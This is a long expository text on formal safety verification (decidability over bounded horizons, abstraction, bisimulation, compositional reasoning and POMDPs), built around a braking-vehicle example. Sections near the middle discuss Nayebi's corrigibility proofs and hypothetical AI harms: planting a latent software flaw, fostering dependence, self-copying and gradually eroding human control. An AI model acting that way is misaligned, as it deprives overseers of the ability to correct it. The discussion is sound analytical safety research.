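A delta-decision needs limits on the number of switches and on the time spent in each mode. Such limits can also help a verifier that gives exact answers. The *horizon* of a guarantee is the length of time or the number of steps it covers. Limiting one does not limit the other, because a run can last for years with a single switch or switch infinitely many times in one second. A limit on steps makes safety decidable for many models, but a limit on time alone does so only for some.

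### A limited number of steps

Suppose the vehicle's controller reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes deliver between 4.9 and 5 m/s² in each interval. Let pₖ and vₖ be the position and speed after k intervals, and bₖ the braking rate in the next interval. Then

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.1vₖ − 0.005bₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1bₖ

To find out whether the vehicle can hit the wall within 4 seconds, the verifier writes out 40 copies of these equations. It then checks whether there exist braking rates b₀, …, b₃₉ that make some pₖ at least 42. This is a single statement about real numbers, so Tarski's procedure decides it. No such rates exist, because even the weakest braking leaves the vehicle at 40.8 m.

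The same method works for any model whose steps follow polynomial formulas. It even works for the piecewise-affine maps that simulate Turing machines, because the question is only whether the machine halts within a fixed number of steps.

The statement about the vehicle has 120 variables: 40 braking rates, 40 positions and 40 speeds. This case is easy because the equations are linear. In general, the running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and an hour of driving would need 36,000 copies of the equations. Substituting one equation into the next doesn't necessarily help, because if each step squares a variable, 40 substitutions produce a polynomial of degree 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

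A bounded horizon may take a long time to check even when the time limit is short to write down. Blanc notes that time-bounded reachability takes only polynomial time for a single starting state and an easily computed rule, but this assumes that the input gives the time limit t in unary, as a row of t marks. In decimal, a limit of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write.

### Infinitely many switches in one second

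*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) proves that reachability remains undecidable under a time limit for rectangular automata, whose variables change at rates within fixed intervals. The proof uses an automaton that simulates any two-counter machine within one second.

The automaton carries out the machine's steps at times 0, 0.75, 0.9375 and so on, with each gap a quarter as long as the one before. After i steps, a variable x stores the count n as 1/4^(i+n). Before the next step, the automaton divides x by 4 to keep the count unchanged, divides x by 16 to raise the count by one, or leaves x as it is to lower the count by one.

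Division by 4 needs a second variable y, which starts at 0. Suppose x = 1:

- x falls to 0 at rate 2, which takes 0.5 seconds. Meanwhile y rises at rate 1 and reaches 0.5.
- y falls to 0 at rate 2, which takes 0.25 seconds. Meanwhile x rises at rate 1 and reaches 0.25.

This division takes 0.75 seconds. A division starting from x = 0.25 takes a quarter as long, so infinitely many divisions fit into one second even though no variable moves fast. The automaton enters its target mode within that second if and only if the machine halts.

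The construction needs variables that both rise and fall. Brihaye and colleagues proved that time-bounded reachability is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never fall. They first rewrite the automaton so that every variable stays between 0 and 1 and resets to 0 after any switch that requires it to equal 1. If variables rise by at most 2 per second, each needs at least half a second to reach 1 again, so a 10-second run with three variables can contain at most 60 such switches.

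A run may contain any number of other switches, but most are unnecessary. If a run goes through the same cycle of modes twice, it can spend the combined time in the first pass and skip the second. Each variable still grows by the same amount, because its growth depends only on the total time in each mode. Brihaye and colleagues keep the first and last reset of each variable at their original times, so the shortened run ends in the same state. With three variables, four modes, six possible switches and rates of at most 2, the shortened run has at most 3,618 switches in any third of a second that contains no exact tests. The verifier then only has to check runs with a limited number of steps.

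A time limit therefore helps with the trip meter that runs at either 10 or 20 m/s. Combining that meter with a few timers can make safety undecidable over unlimited time, but safety over any fixed time is still decidable. For a water tank whose level rises and falls, a time limit helps in this way only if the model meets the reset condition. Comparing two variables, such as the positions of two cars, also makes the time-bounded problem undecidable in general, even if every variable rises at a fixed rate.

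Engineers can often avoid the problem by modelling the controller's delay. If the controller can switch modes only every 0.1 seconds, a time limit also limits the number of steps. But some models have switches that no controller triggers. For example, a modelled ball that keeps half its speed at each bounce will bounce infinitely many times in a finite time.

A time limit can also help with systems that have no switches. Dantam and Pouly show that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide whether a linear system with bounded inputs reaches a given point within a given time. Without the time limit, the question is open. For time-limited systems with two variables, such as the position and speed of a car, the result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

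### The cost of solving one equation

Even without switches, computing a system's motion over one second can be computationally hard. In *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, Kawamura (2010) studied equations of the form h′(t) = g(t, h(t)) with h(0) = 0, for t from 0 to 1. The function g is computable in polynomial time and *Lipschitz*, meaning that the rates of change at two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. The Lipschitz condition guarantees exactly one solution.

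An algorithm can compute n binary digits of the solution with memory polynomial in n by following the motion in exponentially many tiny straight steps. Kawamura proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for some functions g, so a fundamentally faster method is unlikely to exist.

The Lipschitz condition makes this surprising, because it weakens the influence of the solution on its own future. Over a short time, each digit can affect only much less significant digits. Kawamura therefore encoded logical formulas with alternating quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") instead of a computer's memory. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, but evaluating it takes only n rounds, one for each quantifier. Each round uses its own group of digits and passes its results only to the next, less significant group.

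Smoother equations can be easier to solve. Kawamura, Ota and colleagues (2013) showed in *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations* that the problem can remain PSPACE-hard if g has a continuous first derivative. If g has any larger fixed number of continuous derivatives, they showed that the problem can still be hard for the *counting hierarchy*, a class within PSPACE built from problems about counting solutions. If g is analytic, an algorithm can use power series to compute n digits of the solution in polynomial time.

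The vehicle's equations are analytic within each mode, as are most standard physical formulas. A controller that caps its output introduces a kink, but the verifier can treat the two sides of the kink as separate modes. Kawamura's hard functions, by contrast, fit infinitely many logical formulas into ever shorter intervals of time. The computation needed to solve equations is therefore rarely the main obstacle for engineers. However, "polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of digits for a fixed equation and interval, and a longer interval requires more computation.

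### How errors grow with the horizon

A longer horizon may also require more accurate measurements. If two runs of a system with Lipschitz constant L start a distance ε apart, they are at most εe^(LT) apart after time T. With L = 1 per second, an error can grow by a factor of about 2.72 every second, so each second of horizon requires up to log₂ e ≈ 1.44 more bits of starting accuracy. This adds up to as many as 14 bits for ten seconds, 87 for a minute, and about 5,200 for an hour.

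A computer can easily store 5,200 bits, but no sensor can measure a position that accurately. Suppose a sensor is accurate to 1 mm and the verifier needs the position to within 1 m. The verifier can then tolerate error growth of up to a factor of 1,000, and the error can grow that much in 6.9 seconds.

This is an upper limit, and many systems do much better. If the braking vehicle's initial speed is off by 0.01 m/s, its stopping distance changes by about 4 cm, whereas the formula with L = 1 allows 55 cm after 4 seconds. Errors in a stable system shrink over time, so a longer horizon may need no extra accuracy at all. (Errors in the model's equations can accumulate in a similar way, but better sensors do not remove them.)

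Validated reachability tools allow for such errors by computing sets of states that are certain to contain every possible run. A crude version assumes that the vehicle keeps its speed from the start of each interval until the interval ends. With intervals of 1 second, the computed stopping distance is 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 m, so the tool can't show that the vehicle is safe. Intervals of 0.2 seconds give exactly 42 m, which still doesn't prove safety. Intervals of 0.1 seconds give 41 m, which does. A tool that approximates the motion with a quadratic polynomial gets the exact answer, 40 m, in one interval.

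Dantam and Pouly note that the literature on efficient approximations of this kind is vast, but that such methods cannot by themselves decide reachability because they leave points on the boundary of the reachable set unresolved. A developer with a 2 m margin doesn't need to resolve those points. Tools still differ in which models they can handle, and a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP compares them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers models with randomness, and *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites a 2026 competition report on nonlinear dynamics.

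### From four seconds to unlimited time

A guarantee for 4 seconds is enough to keep the braking vehicle safe forever, because by then it has stopped and can stay stopped by keeping its brakes on. In general, a proof over a finite horizon extends to unlimited time if every run ends in a set of safe states where the system can remain. The verifier needs one proof that the system stays safe until it reaches this set and another that it can remain there.

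The horizon has to be long enough to reach the resting state. Suppose a verifier checks only one second ahead, and a vehicle starts braking 30 m from the wall. The vehicle passes the check because it travels only 17.5 m in that second, even though it can no longer avoid a collision.

The vehicle also has to keep driving safely, which it can do if it always has a simple *backup controller* that can bring it to rest from its current state. Every 0.1 seconds, the main controller proposes a new action, and the verifier checks whether the backup could still stop the vehicle after that action. At 20 m/s, the vehicle may therefore keep driving only if the wall is more than 42 m away.

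The safety proof is by induction. The vehicle starts with a backup plan that works, and it adopts a new plan only after the verifier has shown that this plan also ends safely at rest. If the verifier rejects the new plan or runs out of time, the vehicle follows the old one. As with the output filter that Melo and colleagues propose, nobody has to verify the main controller. A slow verifier causes unnecessary stops but doesn't make the vehicle unsafe.

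This works only if a safe resting state exists and remains safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup plan has to include a landing and enough fuel to reach the runway. Switching off a controller may cause harm if a hospital or power grid depends on it. Another vehicle may hit a parked one, so the specification has to state which collisions count as violations.

A system with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a finite horizon covers all time, but that horizon can be impractically long. For a deterministic agent that remembers its last L entries, each a number no larger than B, and whose tools always return an answer, Franco and Gershenson put the limit at (B + 3)^L rounds. With ten entries and B = 255, that is about 10²⁴ rounds. In the worst case, a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices must examine at least (B + 1)^L contexts. A safe resting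 state is much more useful than this limit because the system can reach it quickly.

### A finite horizon for AI agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a finite horizon to AI systems that should be *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. Nayebi first proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is corrigible.

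Nayebi then describes a "decidable island" of agents observed for at most H steps, where H is polynomial in the length of their description. Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The problem is decidable if the agent and environment use finitely many random bits, since a verifier can try every combination, but the proof does not support the polynomial-time claim.

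The algorithm in the proof simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and answers "safe" if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass. More runs would reveal smaller risks, but no fixed number of runs is enough to distinguish every tiny risk from zero. Suppose an agent picks random truth values for 100 variables and misbehaves only if they make a given logical formula true. If exactly one combination makes the formula true, the probability of a violation is about 10⁻³⁰. A fast algorithm for detecting every such risk would solve every problem in NP quickly, which most researchers think is impossible.

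Sampling can efficiently establish only that the risk is below a chosen level. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, you need about three million independent runs without a violation.

Nayebi also proposes a design for corrigible agents. The agent receives separate rewards for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, with the safety rewards weighted more heavily than the task. If the agent learns these rewards and plans without error, the probability of a violation is zero over any finite horizon. Otherwise, the bound on this probability is proportional to the errors, but it also contains the factor

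1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of steps and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less the agent values each later step. With γ = 0.3, the factor is about 73,000 for 10 steps and 12 billion for 20. The learned rewards would have to be extraordinarily accurate for the bound to say anything about a long task.

The design also includes a meter for gradual loss of control, which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If no other violation occurs, Nayebi bounds the probability that the meter exceeds λ within T steps by e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, the bound is 99.6%, so it guarantees almost no protection against gradual loss of control.

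### Harms that arrive too late

A finite horizon is enough to guard against a harm if the verifier can recognise within it when the harm becomes unavoidable. This is possible even for some irreversible harms. For example, a vehicle's stopping distance can be used to determine in advance when a collision becomes unavoidable. Harms that develop slowly or have causes that look harmless at first are more difficult.

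A guarantee that nothing bad happens during the next hour would not cover harms that appear later. An AI system might insert a software flaw that nobody exploits for five years, or give advice that gradually makes an institution unable to work without the system. Extending the horizon to ten years would require a model of how people, companies and governments respond, and small errors could make its predictions useless. For example, in an epidemic that doubles every three days, one missed case can become about a million in 60 days.

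Limiting the harm in each period does not solve the problem either. Suppose a specification allows an AI system to reduce some measure of human control by at most 0.1% per day. Each day's reduction is within the limit, but after 1,000 days at that rate, about 63% of the control is gone. A limit on the total reduction would prevent this, because the system would have to stop once it reached the limit, however long that took.

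Developers can handle some slow harms in this way, by replacing a prediction about the distant future with a condition on the present state. They might limit the total number of copies an AI system makes of itself, or require that people can still run a power grid without it. A verifier can check such a condition at every step, just as it checks the vehicle's stopping distance. The hard part is finding a condition that prevents the harm. The stopping distance formula, v²/(2b), provides one for the vehicle, but nobody has a comparable formula for the point at which a society can no longer take back control from its AI systems.

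## What does a simpler, cautious model buy?

A shorter horizon limits how far ahead a verifier has to look, but it does not reduce the number of states the model can be in. To reduce that number, a developer can verify a simpler model that may overstate the danger but never understates it. If the simpler model is safe, so is the detailed one. If the simpler model is unsafe, the detailed one may still be safe, and the developer has to decide where to add detail.

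### Sound abstraction

A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it through a set of abstract states, a relation a that links detailed states to abstract ones, and a rule g for how abstract states change. If f is the rule for detailed states, the condition is

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

where the semicolon means "and then". The left side takes a detailed step and then translates the result into abstract states. The right side translates first and then takes an abstract step. Every outcome on the left must also be possible on the right. (In the original definition, f and g give probabilities, but the idea is the same without them.)

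Safety carries over if two more conditions hold. Every abstract state linked to a detailed starting state must count as a starting state, and every unsafe detailed state must have a link to an unsafe abstract state. Now take a detailed run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that ends in an unsafe state. One can build a matching abstract run from its end backwards. Some unsafe abstract state aₙ has a link to xₙ. By the formula, some abstract state aₙ₋₁ linked to xₙ₋₁ can step to aₙ, some aₙ₋₂ linked to xₙ₋₂ can step to aₙ₋₁, and so on back to a state a₀ linked to x₀. Since x₀ is a starting state, so is a₀. Every unsafe detailed run therefore has an unsafe abstract counterpart. If the abstract model has no unsafe run, neither does the detailed one. (Whether the detailed model matches reality is a separate question.)

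The converse fails because the abstract model may have runs that match no detailed run. For example, the rectangular model of the braking vehicle limits the speed only to between 0 and 20 m/s, so it allows an 80 m run into the wall.

### Refinement guided by false alarms

A verifier can use such a false alarm to improve the abstraction. It takes the abstract run that hits the wall and checks whether the detailed model has a run through the same abstract states. This check is often decidable because it involves only a finite number of steps. If such a run exists, the system is unsafe. If not, the verifier splits an abstract state so that the false run disappears, then tries again. Researchers call this loop *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

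The 80 m run is false because the vehicle spends only 2 of the 4 seconds above 10 m/s. If the verifier splits the speed range at 10 m/s, the abstract vehicle can travel at up to 20 m/s for 2 seconds and up to 10 m/s for the other 2, so it covers at most 60 m. Repeatedly halving the speed bands lowers this limit to 50, 45, 42.5 and finally, with 32 bands, 41.25 m. The abstract model is then safe, so the vehicle is too.

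In general, n equal bands give a stopping distance of 40 + 40/n metres. For the fragile vehicle, whose wall is exactly 40 metres away, every abstraction of this kind produces a false alarm, so the loop never ends.

Refinement must end if the detailed model has finitely many states. With N states, the verifier can make at most N − 1 splits before every group contains a single state, though N may be enormous. With infinitely many states, refinement also ends if the space is bounded, the system is robustly safe and the verifier keeps shrinking all the cells.

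A verifier that splits only where an alarm occurs may go on forever, even when a simple proof exists. Suppose two trip meters start at zero and both add 1 after every kilometre, and the unsafe states are those in which they disagree. The verifier can remove the alarm at the first kilometre by recording whether each meter reads 1, the alarm at the second by recording whether each reads 2, and so on without end. If it instead records whether the two readings are equal, it finishes at once. When safety is undecidable for a class of models, no method of choosing splits can succeed on every model in the class, because the verifier would then decide safety for that class.

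### Finite models with a known error

An abstraction that works in both directions can also show that a system is unsafe. An exact bisimulation is one such abstraction, but Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, notes that few continuous or hybrid systems have a finite one. In 2007, Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced *approximate bisimulation*, which allows linked states of the two models to be up to ε apart. Whenever one model takes a step, the other must have a matching step that leads to linked states again.

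It follows that every state the detailed model can reach lies within ε of a state the abstract model can reach. As *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) points out, the detailed model is therefore safe if the abstract one always stays more than ε away from the unsafe set. If the abstract model reaches a state more than ε inside the unsafe set, the detailed model is unsafe. If neither condition holds, the abstract model doesn't settle whether the detailed one is safe.

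Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, prove that a finite model of this kind exists on a bounded region if the system is *incrementally stable*, meaning that any two runs with the same inputs converge. They round states to a grid with spacing η and look at the system every τ seconds. Let β(ε, τ) be a bound on the distance that remains after τ seconds between two runs that start ε apart, and let μ be the error from simplifying the inputs. The abstraction stays within ε for all time if

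β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε.

In each step, the old error shrinks to β(ε, τ), while the simplified inputs and the rounding add μ + η/2. The sum of these terms must not exceed the old error, ε. In the cruise controller from the discussion of small errors, the speed error halves every second. With steps of 1 second and no inputs, the condition becomes ε/2 + η/2 ≤ ε, so a grid spacing of 0.1 m/s keeps the abstraction within 0.1 m/s forever. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) proves a similar bound for systems with a second set of inputs, which could represent disturbances.

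Developers can use such a model to design a controller as well as to check one. Girard shrinks the safe region by ε, finds a controller that keeps the abstract model inside the smaller region, and shows how to turn it into a safe controller for the original system. This caution restricts the controller only to a limited extent. If the abstract controller is as permissive as possible, the resulting controller permits every action that the most permissive controller would permit with a safe region shrunk by 2ε.

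Stronger stability allows a coarser grid. For a pendulum with friction, Pola and colleagues needed only 25 states to keep the error below 0.25, an eighth of the range they considered. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) studies a voltage converter with two variables whose errors shrink by only about 0.7% per step, so the rounding error had to be 145 times smaller than ε. A grid of 85 points was too coarse to be useful because its error of 2.6 was far wider than the region in which the converter was supposed to stay. Reducing the error to 0.026 took 642,001 states, which a computer still handled in less than a minute.

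The braking vehicle is not incrementally stable. If two vehicles brake identically but one starts 0.1 m/s faster, the distance between them changes by 0.1 m every second until they stop. Some unstable systems have no approximate bisimulation with a finite model. Pola and colleagues give the example x′ = x, where x can be any real number. A finite model has to link two different values of x to the same abstract state. The runs starting from those values move apart exponentially, until no single abstract state can be within ε of both.

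Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, give up the second direction instead. Their method works for any smooth control system on a bounded region. Each abstract step can end at any grid point near the exact result, and the controller must cope with all of them. For the vehicle, with a spacing of 0.1, steps of 1 second and an exactly known braking rate, each step can end at any of 49 grid points. After four steps, the worst abstract run is at 43 m, so the verifier cannot prove that the vehicle avoids the wall. A spacing of 0.01 reduces the distance to 40.3 m, with the vehicle almost at rest. Even if no controller works for such a one-sided abstraction, one may still exist for the real system.

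### The number of cells

A grid is practical for two variables but not for many. A grid for one vehicle that covers positions from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, both in steps of 0.1, has 1,000 × 300 = 300,000 cells. Five such vehicles have 300,000⁵ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²⁷. A computer that examined a billion combinations per second would need about 77 billion years. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 4 for one vehicle and by 1,024 for five.

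Refinement helps if large parts of the space need little detail, but less so if safety depends on the exact positions and speeds of all five vehicles at once.

### People as nondeterminism

World models for advanced AI usually have to include people, and an accurate model of a person would be even larger than one of a vehicle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, by listing each person's possible behaviours. The model is sound as long as people's actual behaviour is on the list, even if nobody can predict which behaviour will occur.

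A model that allows for more human behaviours is more likely to include what people really do, but it leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe. For example, a pedestrian who stands 1 m from the vehicle's lane and may walk straight into it at any moment, at up to 2 m/s, needs at least 0.5 seconds to reach it. By then, the front of the vehicle must have passed the point where the pedestrian would enter the lane, or the vehicle must be able to stop before that point. At speed v, the vehicle covers v/2 metres in half a second and needs v²/10 metres to stop. At least one of these options is possible at every distance only if v²/10 ≤ v/2, so the vehicle may pass at no more than 5 m/s. If the model also lets the pedestrian sprint at 8 m/s, the limit falls to 1.25 m/s. If it sets no limit on the pedestrian's speed, the vehicle cannot pass at any speed.

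The developer can make the vehicle useful again by shortening the list, for example by assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement while their light is red. The proof then no longer covers someone who crosses on red.

The problem is worse for an AI system that gives advice. If the model lets readers react to any sentence in any way, every possible answer leads to harm in some run, and so does silence. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme funded by the British agency ARIA, mentions specifications that compare the risk of harm with what would happen if the system did nothing. This makes silence acceptable, but the developer still can't prove that any advice is safe without assuming limits on how readers react.

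### Verifying the parts separately

The main way to deal with size is to avoid building the combined model. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1985, each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. The verifier checks each component separately, then checks that the assumptions and guarantees fit together.

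Suppose five vehicles are driving in a line at 20 m/s. Each is designed never to brake harder than 5 m/s², on the assumption that the vehicle ahead won't either. If a follower starts braking 0.1 seconds after the vehicle ahead and then brakes at the full 5 m/s², it needs a gap of just over 2 m to avoid a collision. To check this for all speeds, the verifier needs only the speeds of the two vehicles and the gap between them. On the grid above, that is 300 × 300 × 1,000 = 90 million cells instead of 2.4 × 10²⁷. If the vehicles are identical, checking one pair is enough for a line of any length.

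Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, state the method as a general rule. Let φ be a safety condition on a component's state, α an assumption about its input and γ a guarantee about its output. The verifier checks that

- if φ holds now and the input satisfies α, then φ holds after the next step;
- if φ holds, the output satisfies γ.

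The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption and the whole system's guarantee. None of these checks requires searching through the combined states.

Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified component carries over to the detailed one if a suitable map connects the two. A developer can therefore simplify each part first and combine the certificates afterwards. If the simplification is only approximate, each part receives slightly wrong inputs from its neighbours. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) defines a version of approximate bisimulation that allows for these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build world models in a similar way, by nesting approximate models inside one another, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules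 and molecules as made of atoms. They expect that any model they could verify as a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics would need immense computing power.

### Circular assumptions

On a ring road, each vehicle's guarantee relies on an assumption about the vehicle ahead, so the argument is circular. Such an argument can be invalid. Suppose component A always outputs whatever B is outputting at that moment, and B does the same with A. Each is guaranteed to output 0 as long as the other does, but both can output 1 forever.

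A time delay solves the problem. In Capucci and Myers's rule, a component's output depends only on its current state, and an input can affect only the next state. If all components start in states that satisfy φ, their first outputs satisfy the guarantees. The first inputs then satisfy the assumptions, so φ also holds after one step, and the argument repeats for every later step. On the ring road, the proof isn't circular because each vehicle reacts to what the vehicle ahead did a moment earlier.

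This argument works for rules of the form "never do X", but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If two drivers at a junction each promise to go once the other has gone, both can keep their promises by waiting forever. Capucci and Myers cover only safety conditions and a form of stability, and leave more general specifications to future work.

### Components that interact strongly

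Stability is harder to combine than simple safety conditions. Engineers often prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that behaves like stored energy. The number is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere, and it falls over time unless an outside input pushes it up.

Consider two controllers with Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂ that disturb each other with strength k:

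V₁′ ≤ −V₁ + kV₂

V₂′ ≤ −V₂ + kV₁

Adding the two lines gives (V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −(1 − k)(V₁ + V₂). If k is 0.5, the total falls towards zero, so the combined system is stable. If k is 2, the inequality allows the total to grow by a factor of e every second, even though each controller is stable on its own. Capucci and Myers's framework requires a similar check that the connections do not fully cancel the components' tendency to return to rest. Their worked example is a chain of systems without feedback, each feeding the next, and they leave practical verification tools to future work. Ammann's programme, which funded both authors, aims to use this kind of mathematics to combine continuous, random and nondeterministic models in a common language.

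Checking components separately can also discard useful information about what they share. Suppose the five vehicles always have the same braking rate, which the weather can change to anything between 4 and 6 m/s². A gap of just over 2 m is still enough. But if each vehicle's guarantee includes only that range, the verifier must allow for a leader that stops in 33.3 m and a follower that needs 50 m. With the delay, the required gap rises to about 18.7 m. The developer could add the state of the road to every guarantee, but each separate check gets closer to the size of the combined model as the components share more.

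Developers can't state a precise guarantee for some components. For example, nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so a developer can't say exactly what an image recogniser should do. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Sanjit Seshia and others, who specify safety only for the whole vehicle and automatically infer suitable assumptions and guarantees for its parts.

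If all the checks succeed and the outside world meets the remaining assumptions, the guarantee covers every run of the combined model for all time. The proof for the line of vehicles relies on a limit to how fast each one slows down, so it no longer applies if a vehicle hits an obstacle and stops instantly. To cover that case, each vehicle would have to leave a gap of more than 42 m instead of 2 m.

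## What do chance, hidden facts and neural networks add?

A nondeterministic model lists possible events without their probabilities, so the vehicle counts as unsafe if the list includes even a very unlikely brake failure. A developer who adds probabilities can try to prove that the risk stays below a limit. This takes little computation if the model is small and the controller can observe the model's state. If important facts are hidden, some of the same questions become undecidable. Neural networks add a separate problem, because even a single decision by a network can be hard to check.

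### Chance with a visible state

Suppose worn brakes fail at each stop with probability 1%, a mechanic replaces them after the stop with probability 20%, and they stay in use with probability 79%. Let x be the probability that they fail before the mechanic replaces them, however many stops that takes. Then x = 0.01 + 0.79x, so x is about 4.8%.

A finite model with fixed probabilities is a *Markov chain*. It gives one such equation for each state, and a computer can solve them all in time polynomial in the number of states. If the controller also chooses actions, the model is a *Markov decision process*. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then finds the exact risk under the best or worst choices, also in polynomial time. The braking vehicle has about 84 million states at the resolution used earlier, which is manageable, but a grid for five vehicles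 has about 10²⁷.

### Beliefs are real numbers

Suppose the road is wet with probability 1%, and a wet road halves the braking rate, so the vehicle needs 80 m to stop. The controller cannot observe the road directly, but it has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. The odds of a wet road start at 1 to 99. Each "dry" reading divides them by 9, because that reading is nine times as likely on a dry road as on a wet one. After one such reading, the probability of a wet road is about 0.11%, and after two it is about 0.012%.

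This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Its controller has to act on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The road has only two states, but there are infinitely many beliefs about it. Hidden facts therefore bring real numbers into a finite model, and these can store unlimited data, as positions and speeds did in the models of motion.

A *probabilistic automaton* is a POMDP whose controller observes nothing. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) describes it as a Markov decision process whose actions are the letters of an input word. The *threshold problem* is whether some sequence of actions reaches a given set of states with at least a given probability. No algorithm can decide this for every automaton. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) notes that the problem remains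 undecidable if "at least" is replaced with "more than".

One proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. The puzzle gives a list of pairs of bit strings, and the player chooses a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, so that joining the left strings gives the same text as joining the right strings. With the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1), choosing both in that order gives 101 on each side. No algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists, because the pairs can encode the run of a Turing machine.

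The encoding gives the automaton one action for each pair of strings in the puzzle. A fair coin toss at the start determines whether the automaton follows the left or the right strings. In either case it is "on" or "off", and the probability of "on" stores the joined string in the same base-4 encoding used earlier for stacks. To put a 1 in front of the string, for example, the automaton switches from off to on with probability 3/4 and stays on if it is already on. This changes the probability of "on" from x to x/4 + 3/4.

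Let x and y be the numbers for the left and right strings. Count "on" as a success on the left and "off" as a success on the right. The probability of success is then

p = x/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2,

which is exactly 1/2 if the strings match. Now run two independent copies, and say that harm occurs if the first succeeds and the second does not. The probability of harm is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when p = 1/2. An algorithm that decided whether some non-empty sequence of actions causes harm with probability at least 1/4 would therefore solve Post's puzzle. The two copies together have only 16 states.

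### Approximate answers and fixed controllers

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning without observations is undecidable if plans can have any length. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, planning with observations includes this case, so it is undecidable too.

Madani, Hanks and Condon also ruled out approximation. No algorithm can always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability above 99% or every plan succeeds with probability below 1%, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. In the proof, a successful plan writes out the halting run of a Turing machine many times, and random tests in the model catch forged runs. The earlier robustness results do not apply because they assume disturbances at every step of a run, whereas the tolerance here applies only to the final probability.

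Keeping a risk low is easier than making a success likely. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) presents an algorithm that approximates the lowest probability of reaching a set of states. If those states are unsafe, this probability is the lowest risk that a controller without observations can achieve.

The reason is that the total risk cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by at least some fixed amount only a limited number of times. If we ignore states whose current probability is tiny, and no sequence of actions keeps all the others safe forever, the risk must rise by at least that much within a known number of steps. After the last such rise, some plan keeps all the likely states safe forever, and any further risk comes only from the unlikely ones.

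The *highest* risk matters if the unseen choices belong to other people or to an attacker. No algorithm can approximate it in general, but a verifier can compute an upper bound by assuming that the attacker sees everything, which makes the model an ordinary Markov decision process. This bound can be far too high. For example, if an attacker must guess a hidden coin toss to succeed, the true risk is 50% but the bound is 100%.

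Verifying a finished controller is easier. If the controller has finite memory, it forms a Markov chain together with the finite model, and the verifier can compute its exact risk. Hidden facts don't prevent this, because the verifier has the whole model even though the controller does not. The undecidable problem is to find a good enough controller or to cover all possible controllers. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that threshold questions remain undecidable even if controllers must have finite memory, since that memory can still be of any size. If memory is limited to a small size, deciding whether a controller can bring the probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, according to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*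 (2024).

Checking whether harm has any chance of occurring can also be easier than checking whether its probability stays below a threshold, because the first check only requires searching the model for a path to an unsafe state. But this is not true of every kind of specification. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009) shows that it is undecidable whether some infinite sequence of actions has a positive probability of visiting certain states infinitely often.

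### A finite horizon with hidden facts

A limit on the number of steps makes all these threshold questions decidable. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding a good plan for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. Without observations, the problem is NP-complete, because a plan is then a list of actions, which a computer can check quickly.

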